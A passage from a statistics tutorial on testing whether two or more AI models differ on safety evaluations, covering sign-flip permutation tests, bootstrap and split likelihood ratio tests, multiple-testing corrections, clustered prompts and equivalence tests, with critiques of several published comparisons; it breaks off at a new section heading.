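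He and colleagues tested the procedure with 100 observations, 120 predictors and either 20 or 120 responses. Without splitting, the false-alarm rate was too high in every case. With one split it was closer to the nominal level but unstable, and with 200 splits it was well controlled. Using 200 splits also gave more power than using one as the signal grew. Each setting had only 200 simulated data sets, so an estimated 5% error rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

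These simulations also selected the 20% of predictors most strongly related to the responses. A plain comparison of two models has no predictors to select, so the inflation from reusing the data could be quite different. The argument for principal components is also weaker for such a comparison. In a regression, a strong predictor makes the responses vary, so the leading components tend to contain its effect. A constant gap between two models adds no variance to the differences, so the usual components, which are computed after subtracting the average, capture it only by chance.

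With 30 prompts, a 3-to-7 split leaves 9 for choosing the components and 21 for the test. Nine prompts determine at most eight components, and those are unreliable estimates of the main directions among 60 criteria. Suppose, optimistically, that five components still contain the whole difference between the models, and that a test on all 30 prompts would have about 77% power if the same five components were fixed in advance. The test on 21 prompts then has 54% power.

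Combining the splits also requires a correction factor, which is 6.3 for $J=200$ and $\gamma_{\min}=1/200$. If every split gave the same p-value, it would have to be below 0.008 for the combined result to be significant at 5%. At the 0.008 level, a single test on 21 prompts has only 23% power. Repeated splitting may have more power than this because the p-values vary, but with so few prompts a developer would usually do better to fix the harm categories in advance and test on all 30 prompts.

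## Calibrating the test by swapping the two models' scores

A developer who scores 40 prompts pass or fail on 20 correlated criteria can't use Hotelling's F law, which requires normal scores, or the coin tosses for discordant prompts, which cover only one criterion per prompt. But if the two models behave alike, their labels are interchangeable, so the developer can swap them at random many times and see how large the statistic gets by chance.

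### The sign-flip test

Swapping the models' scores on a prompt reverses the sign of that prompt's difference vector, so the whole test works on the differences.

1. For each prompt $i$, subtract model B's scores from model A's to get a vector $d_i$ with one entry per criterion.
2. Choose a statistic that grows as the models move apart, and compute it from $d_1,\dots,d_n$.
3. Toss a fair coin for each prompt. On tails, multiply the whole vector $d_i$ by −1.
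4. Recompute the statistic from the flipped data.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for all $2^n$ sign patterns or, if that is too many, for $R$ random ones.

With all the patterns, the p-value is the share whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one. With $R$ random patterns, of which $h$ reach the observed value, it is

$$p=\frac{1+h}{1+R}.$$

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) compares ways of giving a model feedback on code. It uses all the swap patterns for up to 20 tasks and 100,000 random patterns for 36 tasks.

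The statistic can be $W$, $T^2$, a sum of squares or the largest single difference, so the test also works with more criteria than prompts. With a single pass-or-fail criterion and the absolute total as the statistic, the test is McNemar's exact test.

The added 1 stands for the observed data, which are one of the possible patterns. Without it, the p-value would be zero whenever no random pattern reached the observed value. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, warn that this is most harmful when cut-offs are strict. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests with 999 flips each and requires a p-value below 0.00005. If the models are equally safe, the observed statistic exceeds all 999 flips with probability 1/1,000, so without the added 1 each test would reject 20 times as often as intended. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that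 the correction is necessary for the guarantee. The correction also sets a lower limit on the p-value. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), an AI safety study that uses 10,000 flips throughout, cannot obtain a p-value below 1/10,001.

### A worked example with six prompts

Suppose two models answer six prompts, and we score each answer pass or fail on three criteria. An entry of 1 means only model A failed, and 0 means the models agreed.

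| Prompt | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The statistic is the sum of the squared column totals, and its observed value is $5^2+4^2+1^2=42$. Six prompts have $2^6=64$ sign patterns, few enough to list.

| Value of the statistic | 42 | 30 | 26 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
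|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patterns | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 20 | 18 |

Only two of the 64 patterns reach 42, the observed one and the one that swaps the two models' scores on every prompt. The p-value is $2/64=0.031$, so the joint test rejects at the 5% level.

None of the separate tests is significant at the 5% level. On criterion 1, all five discordant prompts go against model A, which gives an exact two-sided p-value of $2/2^5=0.0625$. The p-values are 0.125 for criterion 2 and 1 for criterion 3. The joint test gives stronger evidence of a difference because it combines criteria 1 and 2, including prompts 2 and 4, where only one of the two criteria is discordant.

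### Why the whole vector has to flip

Criteria 1 and 2 fail together on three of the six prompts. Flipping the sign of a whole vector keeps such pairs together, since the product of any two of its entries stays the same. If $s_i=\pm1$ is the sign, then $(s_id_{ij})(s_id_{ik})=s_i^2\,d_{ij}d_{ik}=d_{ij}d_{ik}$. Summed over prompts, these products measure how the criteria vary together under the null hypothesis. The sums are the same in all 64 sign patterns, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate a correlation.

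Flipping each entry separately would break up the pairs. The table has ten nonzero entries, so there would be 1,024 sign patterns, of which 8 reach 42. The p-value would be 0.008, a quarter of the correct one, because the calculation would count two criteria that failed together on one prompt as two independent pieces of evidence.

### The choice of statistic

The test has the right size with any statistic, but the p-value can be very different. For the six prompts, $T^2=65$ and $W=6\log14=15.8$. The chi-square approximation with three degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.001, and the exact F distribution for normal data gives 0.032. The sign-flip test with $W$ gives 0.19, because 12 of the 64 sign patterns have this value of $W$ and none has a larger one.

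The sum of squares is smaller for most of those 12 patterns. $T^2$ allows any weighting of the criteria, including negative weights, so it treats patterns in which the criteria point in opposite directions as equally extreme. The sum of squares gives more weight to criteria that are positively correlated, as they are here. As with the sum and the maximum, a developer must choose the statistic before seeing the results.

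### What the guarantee requires

Suppose an analyst knows each difference vector except for its sign. If swapping the models' scores on a prompt leaves their joint distribution unchanged, all 64 patterns are equally likely to be the real one. A test that rejects only for the two patterns with the value 42 therefore gives a false alarm with probability 2/64, whatever distribution the scores have. Hemerik and Goeman prove the general result, including the case where the patterns are drawn at random.

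Their proof requires the set of flip patterns to form a group, meaning that it includes the pattern that flips nothing and that applying any two patterns in a row gives another pattern in the set. The set of all $2^n$ patterns is a group, but the set of patterns that flip exactly half of the prompts is not. Hemerik and Goeman cite earlier warnings that the corresponding "balanced" permutations cause too many false alarms.

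The test is often conservative when scores take few values. In the example, its size is 3.1%, because also rejecting at 30 would raise it to 6.25%, above the 5% level. Rejecting at 30 with probability 0.6 would make the size exactly 5%, but then a random number could decide the outcome.

Swapping the scores assumes *exchangeability*, which is a stronger condition than equal averages. Suppose a candidate is slightly safer than the current model on 90% of prompts, with a difference of −1, and much worse on the rest, with a difference of +9. The average difference is zero. In a sample of ten prompts, all the differences are −1 with probability 35%, and the sign-flip p-value is then 0.002. If the developer wants to test only the averages, the false-alarm rate is at least 35%. With 100 prompts it falls to about 7%. *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions*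 (2019) proves that for a sum of independent contributions with mean zero, the false-alarm rate tends to the nominal level as their number grows, even if the contributions are very skewed. With few prompts, however, the test may reject only because the models distribute their failures differently.

The units also have to be independent, so a developer who writes several prompts from one template has to swap the models' scores on all of them together. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that configure software environments, has 14 families of related tasks and swaps the scores for each family as a whole. This leaves $2^{14}=16{,}384$ patterns of swaps. In a comparison of two Gemini models, 24 of these patterns gave results at least as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value was 0.0015.

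Flipping by template reduces the number of independent units. If prompts 1, 3 and 6 in the worked example came from one template, there would be four units and 16 patterns, and the p-value would rise from 0.031 to 0.125. For $n$ independent units, a two-sided p-value based on all patterns cannot be below $2/2^n$, because reversing every sign gives the same value of the statistic. With five units, the p-value is at least 0.0625, so the test cannot reject at the 5% level. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025), which presents a protocol for judging small improvements, describes this caution as desirable in very small samples because the protocol is meant to prevent premature claims of progress. The same caution is a drawback in a safety test, where a failure to reject could hide a real decline.

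### Several answers to each prompt

If each model answers every prompt ten times, the developer should average the ten scores for each model and then flip one difference vector per prompt. The repeated answers reduce the noise in each vector but do not add independent units.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* to test whether language models give less varied answers than people. They collected 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 models, calculated one difference per prompt between the similarity of the model answers and that of the human answers, and randomly flipped the signs of these differences 20,000 times. Each prompt had only about three human answers, so the two sides were not exchangeable even under the null hypothesis, and the test relied on the differences being roughly symmetric.

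Sampling unequal numbers of answers from the two models can cause frequent false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose two identical models each fail 2% of the time on every prompt, and the developer samples 50 answers per prompt from A but only one from B. Over 40 prompts, B has a 45% chance of never failing. When that happens, A's average failure rate is above zero on about 25 prompts and B's is zero on all of them, so the p-value is tiny. This makes the false-alarm rate about 45%. Sampling the same number of answers from each model restores exchangeability.

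Another option is to shuffle individual answers within a prompt. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, do this for a single prompt. They sample the same number of answers under two conditions, such as two models, and measure how similar the answers are in meaning. They pool the answers and split them at random to obtain the null distribution without calling the models again. Ten answers from each model can be split in 184,756 ways, so even one prompt can give a small p-value, but the result applies only to that prompt. Shuffling answers within every prompt tests whether the models behave identically on each one, as does the conditional likelihood with several answers per prompt.

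Paraphrases are another source of variation. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026), which concerns language models that simulate survey respondents, recommends using more than one wording of each prompt. It also recommends a permutation test on a summary for each wording over the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

### The parametric bootstrap

Swapping scores works only if the two models are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. Suppose the developer wants to test whether the gap between them is the same in English, Spanish and Hindi. Under this null hypothesis, one model may be worse by the same amount in all three languages, and random swaps would wrongly remove that gap.

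The parametric bootstrap can handle this case. The analyst fits the statistical model under the null hypothesis, simulates many data sets of the same size from the fit, and refits both versions to each one to compute $W$. The p-value is again $(1+h)/(1+R)$, where $h$ is now the number of simulated values of $W$ at least as large as the observed one.

This can be exact for normal scores. The null distribution of Hotelling's statistic does not depend on the covariance matrix, so errors in the fitted matrix don't matter. The same is true of the regression tests, where the null distribution of $W$ comes from the logarithm of a product of independent beta variables.

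Pass-or-fail scores are harder to simulate. If neither model fails a criterion in 40 prompts, the fitted failure rate is zero and no simulated model fails it. The analyst also has to specify how failures on 20 criteria occur together. Simulating them independently repeats the mistake of flipping entries separately.

The bootstrap can also lack a guaranteed false-alarm rate when the likelihood ratio has an irregular distribution. In *Universal Inference*, Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019) test whether data come from one normal distribution or a mixture of two. In their simulation with 200 observations, the bootstrap test kept its false-alarm rate below the nominal level and had more power than their method. But they point out that nobody has proved the bootstrap controls this rate for this problem, even in large samples.

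### The split likelihood ratio test

Their own method is valid for any sample size and needs none of the smoothness conditions behind Wilks's theorem. The analyst divides the prompts at random into two groups, $D_0$ and $D_1$. The first estimate, $\hat\theta_1$, comes from $D_1$ without the null hypothesis. The second, $\hat\theta_0$, maximises the likelihood on $D_0$ under the null hypothesis. The statistic compares both on $D_0$:

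$$U=\frac{\mathcal L_0(\hat\theta_1)}{\mathcal L_0(\hat\theta_0)},\qquad\text{reject if } U>\frac1\alpha .$$

For a 5% test, the threshold for $U$ is 20, whatever the number of criteria. On the scale of $W$ this is $2\log20=5.99$, far below the chi-square cut-off of 31.4 for 20 criteria. The two thresholds can't be compared directly, though, because $\log U$ is often negative and $W$ never is. The unrestricted estimate in $W$ comes from the same data as the likelihood, whereas $\hat\theta_1$ comes from other prompts and may fit $D_0$ badly.

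For the proof, let $\theta^*$ be the true parameter and $\psi$ any other fixed value. The average of $\mathcal L_0(\psi)/\mathcal L_0(\theta^*)$ over possible data is at most 1, because multiplying the ratio by the true density leaves the density for $\psi$, which integrates to at most 1. Since $\hat\theta_1$ does not depend on $D_0$, it can replace $\psi$. If the null hypothesis is true, replacing $\theta^*$ with $\hat\theta_0$ can only increase the denominator, so $U$ has a mean of at most 1. Since $U$ is nonnegative, Markov's inequality implies that it exceeds 20 with probability at most 1/20.

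The disadvantage is a loss of power. Wasserman and colleagues analyze $m$ uncorrelated normal averages with known variances. For large $m$, the squared radius of the confidence region is about four times that of the ordinary likelihood ratio region. The squared radius is proportional to $1/n$, so the developer needs about four times as many prompts for the same precision.

Averaging $U$ over many random splits recovers some of the loss. The average also has a mean of at most 1, so the threshold stays at 20, whereas combining p-values from repeated splits required a correction factor. *Gaussian universal likelihood ratio testing* (Dunn, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) shows that, with averaging, the ratio of squared radii tends to about 3/2 instead of 4. For 20 criteria, if the models differ enough for the ordinary test to have 80% power, the paper's formulas give about 50% power for the averaged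 test and about 11% for a single split.

According to Dunn and colleagues, *On the choice of the splitting ratio* (2022) finds that a test of many averages at once should use more than half of the data for the estimate and the rest for the likelihood. *Universal inference for variance components* (2025) describes a more powerful version of the single-split test, which replaces the threshold $1/\alpha$ with $V/\alpha$, where $V$ is a random number between 0 and 1. This version is still valid, but two analysts with the same data and the same split can reach different conclusions.

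All these figures assume known variances. With 40 prompts and 20 criteria whose covariance matrix is unknown, an even split leaves 20 prompts for the likelihood. The null hypothesis then fits those prompts so closely that $\log U$ averages −216 or less when the models do not differ, and no realistic difference between them would raise it to the threshold of $\log 20 \approx 3$. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) mentions work on improving the method's power when there are many such nuisance parameters. For a paired comparison of two models, the sign-flip test is usually better, and the split test is more useful where no other valid calibration exists.

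### Finding the criteria that differ

The joint null hypothesis is false if the models differ on even one criterion, so rejecting it does not show which criteria differ. Then testing each criterion at the 5% level is unsafe, because the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of criteria on which the models do not differ.

Holm's method controls the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of making even one false claim. It multiplies the smallest of $m$ p-values by $m$, the next by $m-1$ and so on. If an adjusted value would fall below the one before it, the method raises it to match, which can produce ties. When *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, applies Holm's method to all 36 pairs of nine models, three pairs get the same adjusted p-value of 0.065. Tied values are useful for deciding which claims pass the threshold but do not measure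 the evidence for each pair precisely.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the *false discovery rate*. *BONuS* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) defines this as the expected share of rejections that are false, counting the share as zero if there are no rejections. The method finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, then flags the criteria with the $k$ smallest p-values. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a certain sense.

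The choice of which error rate to control can change the conclusions. In one set of 195 comparisons, Davey and colleagues found 122 significant positive gaps with Holm's method and 161 with Benjamini–Hochberg. In another set of 299, where the gaps were mostly larger, the counts were 271 and 280. Holm's method suits a developer who would block a release over any flagged criterion, since a single false positive would block it by mistake. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a developer choosing criteria to investigate further, since a few false leads do little harm.

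Both methods need many flips because Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by 299. With 20,000 flips, the smallest possible p-value after this correction is 0.015. With 1,000 flips it would be 0.30, and no comparison could be significant.

Peter Westfall and Stanley Young proposed a method that also controls the family-wise error rate but accounts for the correlation between criteria. The analyst can reuse the sign flips from the joint test. If the criteria have different scales, the analyst first standardises the totals. For each flip, the analyst then records the largest absolute total on any criterion. A criterion's adjusted p-value is the share of flips whose largest total is at least as large as the absolute total observed for that criterion. If 20 criteria were copies of one another, the largest total would behave like a single total, so a z-score of 1.96 would be enough, whereas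 Holm's method would still require 3.02 for the first claim.

For the six prompts, the methods give the following p-values.

| Criterion | Separate exact test | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The maximum method leaves criterion 1's p-value unchanged, because no other criterion can reach a total of 5. No method identifies an individual criterion at the 5% level, although the joint p-value is 0.031. The developer can make the weaker claim that at least one of criteria 1 and 2 differs, because the joint test is significant for every set of criteria that contains both, including the two alone (p = 0.031).

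Results for the maximum method depend on how the analyst implements it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tests a version that resamples the data instead of flipping signs. It finds that this version has trouble with discrete or bounded scores with few prompts, and no advantage over a simple correction for independent tests until there are around 200 prompts. It recommends the simple correction for confidence intervals with fewer than 100 prompts.

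Developers can check the false-alarm rate of a whole procedure on their own prompts. *Measured or Real?* (2026), a study of when model-based measurements can be compared, randomly reassigned the models' complete scores on each item to remove any real differences, then counted how often its procedure still reported at least one difference. With 200 repetitions on each of four benchmarks, the rates were 5% to 7%, consistent with the nominal 5% given simulation error.

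The same approach works for more than two models. *PerfArena* (2026) ranks 13 language models by the speed of the code they write. It first shuffles the models' labels within each group of comparable solutions to test whether the models differ at all. It then compares all 78 pairs with Holm's correction, resampling whole problems because solutions to the same problem in different programming languages are correlated. One of its two competitions has only ten problems, which leaves the pairwise tests with little power.

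### Which model is safer

The joint p-value also doesn't show which model is worse. In the six-prompt example, the statistic would still be 42 and the p-value 0.031 if the two models had each other's results, or if model A were worse on criteria 1 and 3 but better on criterion 2. A developer who concluded from the rejection that A is less safe would be right in the original data and wrong if the results were exchanged. In the mixed case, it would be unclear which model is safer.

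A test for direction needs a signed statistic, such as the sum of all the entries in the table. Here the sum is 10, and only the observed pattern among the 64 reaches it, so the one-sided p-value is $1/64=0.016$. In the variant where model A is better on criterion 2, the sum is only 2, and the test gives no convincing evidence either way.

Such a total treats a privacy leak and a toxic answer as equally bad. The developer has to choose the weights before the evaluation, and the test provides no basis for choosing them. A well-chosen total can also have much more power than a likelihood ratio test, as the pooled test for benchmarks did. This is because, as Li and colleagues note, a likelihood ratio test searches over all possible directions.

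## Statistical tests in published model comparisons

When published model comparisons include error bars, they usually rely on the central limit theorem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this approach on simulated pass-or-fail evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 data sets of each size for each accuracy. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. A test that rejects any accuracy outside the interval would therefore reject the true accuracy 7.5% of the time, rather than the nominal 5%.

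### Normal intervals with few prompts

The shortfall is larger when failures are rare. A normal 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate, and the estimated standard error is zero if the model never fails. A model that fails 2% of the time will have no failures in 13% of evaluations with 100 prompts, and the interval then contains only 0. The interval therefore contains the true rate only about 87% of the time.

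The likelihood ratio test with the chi-square cut-off hardly helps, because after 100 passes its interval runs from 0 to 1.9%, which still excludes 2%. For a single model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval computes the standard error at each hypothetical rate instead of the observed one, and its upper limit here is 3.7%. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all rates as equally likely, and its upper limit is 3.6%.

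The approach they criticise comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. For two models that answer the same $n$ questions, Miller takes the difference $d_i$ on each question and uses one of two standard errors for the average difference:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i(d_i-\bar d)^2}{n(n-1)}},\qquad \text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

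The second formula is for questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. It adds up the deviations within each group $c$ before squaring, so deviations in the same direction make the standard error larger. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error of a single model's score was three times the ordinary one.

If two models' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but the formula it uses gives one half.)

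Miller compares the paired t-statistic with the normal cut-off of 1.96. When the differences are normally distributed, this raises the false positive rate modestly, from the nominal 5% to about 8% with ten prompts and 5.7% with 40. The error is larger when failures are rare. For example, if only the candidate fails on 6% of prompts and only the current model fails on 2%, the true gap is 4 points. With 30 prompts, 8% of evaluations would then have no prompt on which the models differ, and the interval would be the single point 0. Overall, the nominal 95% interval would contain the true gap about 84% of the time.

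Bowyer and colleagues found the same weakness in simulated paired comparisons, where the two models' results were usually positively correlated. With few questions, every non-Bayesian interval they tried contained the true difference far too rarely. They recommend a Bayesian interval that accounts for the pairing. Their program draws 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation, weights each by the likelihood of the observed results, and computes the interval from the weighted sample. They consider a simpler Bayesian interval that ignores the pairing a reasonable substitute.

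This comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian methods, because the main simulations draw the true values from the distribution that the analysis assumes, which guarantees that Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average. When Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions, Bayesian coverage was generally still at least as good as that of the normal intervals. A developer who only wants to know whether two models differ can use McNemar's exact test, which needs no prior distribution but does not estimate the size of the gap.

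The reporting format Miller suggests also allows a joint test across benchmarks. For two fictional models, Miller gives paired differences of +2.5 points on MATH (standard error 0.7), −3.1 on HumanEval (standard error 2.1) and −2.7 on MGSM (standard error 1.7). Dividing each difference by its standard error, squaring the results and adding them gives 17.5, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.0006 under a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The chi-square approximation is reasonable here because there are only three benchmarks and the smallest has 164 questions.

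### Twenty models on ten safety domains

In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) compared 20 commercial models on ten safety domains, including misinformation, self-harm and privacy. Each model answered the same 250 prompts, 25 per domain, and an automated judge marked every answer safe or unsafe. Contreras dropped 24 prompts that the judge had scored inconsistently, which left 226.

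To test whether the models differed, Contreras used a one-way analysis of variance, which compares the spread among the models' averages with the spread of scores within each model. The result was $F(19,180)=1.68$ ($p=0.04$). No pair of models differed significantly under Tukey's method, which compares all pairs while controlling the family-wise error rate, although the models' averages ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%.

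The test has 180 degrees of freedom for error, which with 20 models implies 200 observations, so each model's ten domain averages served as its replicates. But these averages measure different things. Across models, the average score was 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. The one-way test treats this gap as random noise within each model, even though every model was tested on the same easy and hard domains.

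Contreras also tested for differences between domains and reported $F(9,190)=37.37$. The two F values are enough to redo the first test with domains as blocks, which is the equivalent of pairing for more than two models. The first implies that differences between models account for $19\times1.68/(19\times1.68+180)=15.1\%$ of the total sum of squares. By the same calculation, differences between domains account for 63.9%. That leaves 21.0% for error, with 171 degrees of freedom, so

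$$F(19,171)=\frac{0.151/19}{0.210/171}\approx6.4.$$

Treating domains as blocks lowers the p-value from 0.04 to less than one in a billion. The original Tukey comparison required a gap of about 41 points between two models, given the reported standard deviation of 26 points across all 200 scores, but the best and worst models were only 34 points apart. With domains as blocks, the required gap is about 21 points, and each of the six highest-scoring models differs significantly from each of the three lowest. Ignoring the pairing of scores by domain is enough to explain why the original comparison found no significant differences, which Contreras attributes to the small number of domains.

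The corrected F value is still approximate because it assumes equal error variance in every domain, but the standard deviation across models was 6.7 points for misinformation and 24.9 for sexually explicit content. An analyst could avoid this assumption by randomly shuffling the 20 models' scores within each domain, which extends the sign-flip test to more than two models. With results for individual prompts, the analyst could shuffle within each prompt instead.

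No statistical test protects against a judge that scores some models more leniently than others. Contreras works at Aymara, the company whose tool wrote the prompts and scored the answers. A human rater checked 226 of the answers and agreed with the tool on 93% of them.

### Six models on shared questions

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, uses individual questions as blocks. The study compares six open models of about seven billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, where their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. The underlying statistical model is

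$$\text{score}=\text{overall average}+\text{model effect}+\text{question effect}+\text{noise}.$$

Adding question effects to the test of whether all six models are equally accurate raises the test statistic from $F(5,8976)=2.90$ ($p=0.013$) to $F(5,7480)=4.45$ ($p=0.0005$). The gain is smaller than in the 20-model safety study because single pass-or-fail answers contain a lot of noise that blocking by question cannot remove.

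Mandujano Reyes also ran a Friedman test, which ranks the models on each question and does not assume normal scores. It gave a chi-square statistic of 22.2 with five degrees of freedom, and the study presents this agreement as a check on the F test. For pass-or-fail scores, however, the Friedman statistic is a function of $F$. With $n$ questions and $k$ models,

$$\chi^2=\frac{n(k-1)F}{F+n-1}=\frac{1497\times5\times4.45}{4.45+1496}=22.2.$$

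The two tests therefore always rank data sets in the same order and differ only in their cut-offs. Their agreement confirms that the cut-off hardly matters with 1,497 questions, but it is not separate evidence that the models differ.

The pairwise comparisons depend more on the method. Five of the 15 pairs differ significantly at the 5% level before correction, and three still do after Holm's correction. In a simulation of four equally accurate models on 400 questions, uncorrected tests of all six pairs produced at least one false positive 19% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the F test.

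The study extends this statistical model to questions that fall into clusters, such as the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, by adding one random effect per subject. It claims that this reproduces Miller's clustered standard error for two models, but the subject effect is the same for every model, so it cancels, like the question effect, when the analyst subtracts one model's score from another's. The statistical model therefore treats the score differences within a subject as independent, whereas Miller's formula allows them to be correlated. The analyst has to add a random effect for each combination of model and subject to allow for one model being better at law and the other at chemistry.

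### Many prompts from few sources

Clustering is a particular risk when a developer produces prompts from templates. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured its effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template has many variants with different names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, changing the number of templates they came from, and recorded how much one model's average score varied.

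| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of score, points | Coverage, ordinary 95% interval | Coverage, resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval has nearly the same width in every row because its formula treats the 100 problems as independent. Resampling whole templates accounts for the clustering, but ten templates are too few to estimate how much templates vary.

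The survey statistician's *design effect* explains most of this. If the scores on two problems from the same source have correlation $\rho$, drawing $V$ problems from each source multiplies the variance of the average by

$$1+(V-1)\rho.$$

Qiu estimated $\rho=0.74$ for templates, so ten variants per template multiply the variance by 7.7. The 100 problems then give as much information as about 13 independent ones. The standard error should be 2.8 times as large. A normal interval too narrow by this factor covers the true value 52% of the time, close to the 51% in the table.

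The formula predicts the ratio between the last and first rows less well. It predicts that the standard deviation with ten templates is 2.8 times that with 100, but in held-out data it was 3.5 times. The 100-template sample includes a large share of all the available templates, so its average varies less than the formula assumes. Correcting for this raises the predicted ratio to 3.5.

If an evaluation has too few sources to estimate $\rho$, researchers can take a value from earlier results. Qiu widened the ordinary intervals using a value of $\rho$ from separate pilot questions, and coverage rose to between 93% and 98% in the clustered designs. The same correction worked less well for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage reached only 76% with ten templates.

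SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks from 12 code repositories, has a much smaller $\rho$ of about 0.03. Coverage still fell to 83% when all 40 tasks came from one repository. Resampling repositories gave zero coverage in that case, because every resample of one repository is the same.

These figures describe a single model's score. In a paired comparison, $\rho$ is instead the correlation between the two models' score *differences* on two prompts from the same template. It may be much lower, since shared difficulty cancels. But with ten prompts per template, even a $\rho$ of 0.2 multiplies the variance by 2.8 and raises the false positive rate of a nominal 5% test to about 24%. A developer can estimate this correlation from earlier comparisons that used the same templates.

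### No significant difference and equivalence

Developers often want to show that a change has not affected safety. Failing to reject the null hypothesis cannot establish this, because the data may be too sparse to reveal a difference. In an extreme example, ProEval's Hotelling test could not distinguish any two models.

One such change is speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a small draft model propose tokens (words or parts of words) that a larger target model then checks. In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether an unsafe draft model could affect the final answers when the target always chooses its most likely token. The main experiment compared three target models with and without speculative decoding on the same 953 prompts from four safety benchmarks and two tests of general ability.

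McNemar's test gave p-values of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.625 for the three models. Each comparison had two to four discordant prompts, and the exact test needs at least six to give a p-value below 0.05.

The number of discordant prompts is much better evidence than these p-values, because the gap between two pass rates cannot exceed the rate of discordant prompts. With four discordant prompts out of 953, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about 1%. If the prompts are independent and representative, speculative decoding therefore changes the overall pass rate by at most about one percentage point.

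An equivalence test formalises this reasoning by reversing the null hypothesis. The analyst first chooses a margin, 3 percentage points in this study, and the null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large in either direction. The analyst tests each direction at the 5% level and claims equivalence only if both tests reject, which happens when a 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. An analyst with too little data therefore makes no claim, instead of giving a false assurance of safety.

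Kadadekar reports that 25 of 27 comparisons on individual benchmarks passed this test, but many of these passes are doubtful. If the true difference is 3 points, at least 3% of prompts must be discordant on average, so the probability of seeing none in $n$ prompts is at most $0.97^n$. This bound first falls below 5% at 99 prompts. TruthfulQA contributed 50 prompts, so even perfect agreement on them could not establish equivalence within 3 points.

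An unpaired test is even less able to show equivalence. The study's script takes only the number of safe answers under each condition, which discards the pairing. With 100 prompts per condition and a refusal rate of 79%, the standard error of the difference is 5.8 points. The 90% interval then extends almost 10 points on either side of the observed difference, even if the two observed rates are identical. An unpaired test would need about 1,000 prompts per condition to establish equivalence, but the study's sample report marks this case as equivalent with 100.

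Another experiment changed the number format used in the computation. On one benchmark of 120 jailbreak prompts, the rate of safe answers rose by 2.7 points, and the study again reports a pass. With a margin of 3 points, passing would require a standard error below 0.2 points, which would take at least 7,900 independent prompts even with pairing. The study therefore probably counted a pass whenever the observed difference was below 3 points, without allowing for sampling error.

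In the two comparisons that did not pass, both conditions scored 100%, so the estimated standard error was zero and the usual calculation failed. These comparisons came from the two tests of general ability, which had 200 and 285 prompts. Perfect agreement on that many prompts is enough, however, for an exact test to establish equivalence.

Kadadekar applied Holm's correction to 11 comparisons, which lowered the p-value required for the first claim of a difference to 0.0045. The correction reduces false alarms but also makes real changes harder to detect, so a lack of significant differences after it should not reassure a developer who hopes to find no change. Equivalence tests need no such correction if the developer requires every benchmark to pass, because a single failure blocks the claim of equivalence.

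The study's strongest evidence is a direct comparison of outputs, which requires no statistical test. When Kadadekar replaced the ordinary draft model with one trained to prefer harmful answers, all 4,006 outputs remained byte-for-byte identical. The algorithm should produce this result when the target model always picks its most likely token, and a fixed scoring rule gives identical text identical scores. The conclusion about changing the number format has weaker support, because only 36% to 53% of outputs stayed the same and the conclusion relies on the doubtful equivalence tests.

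### A safety table in a system card

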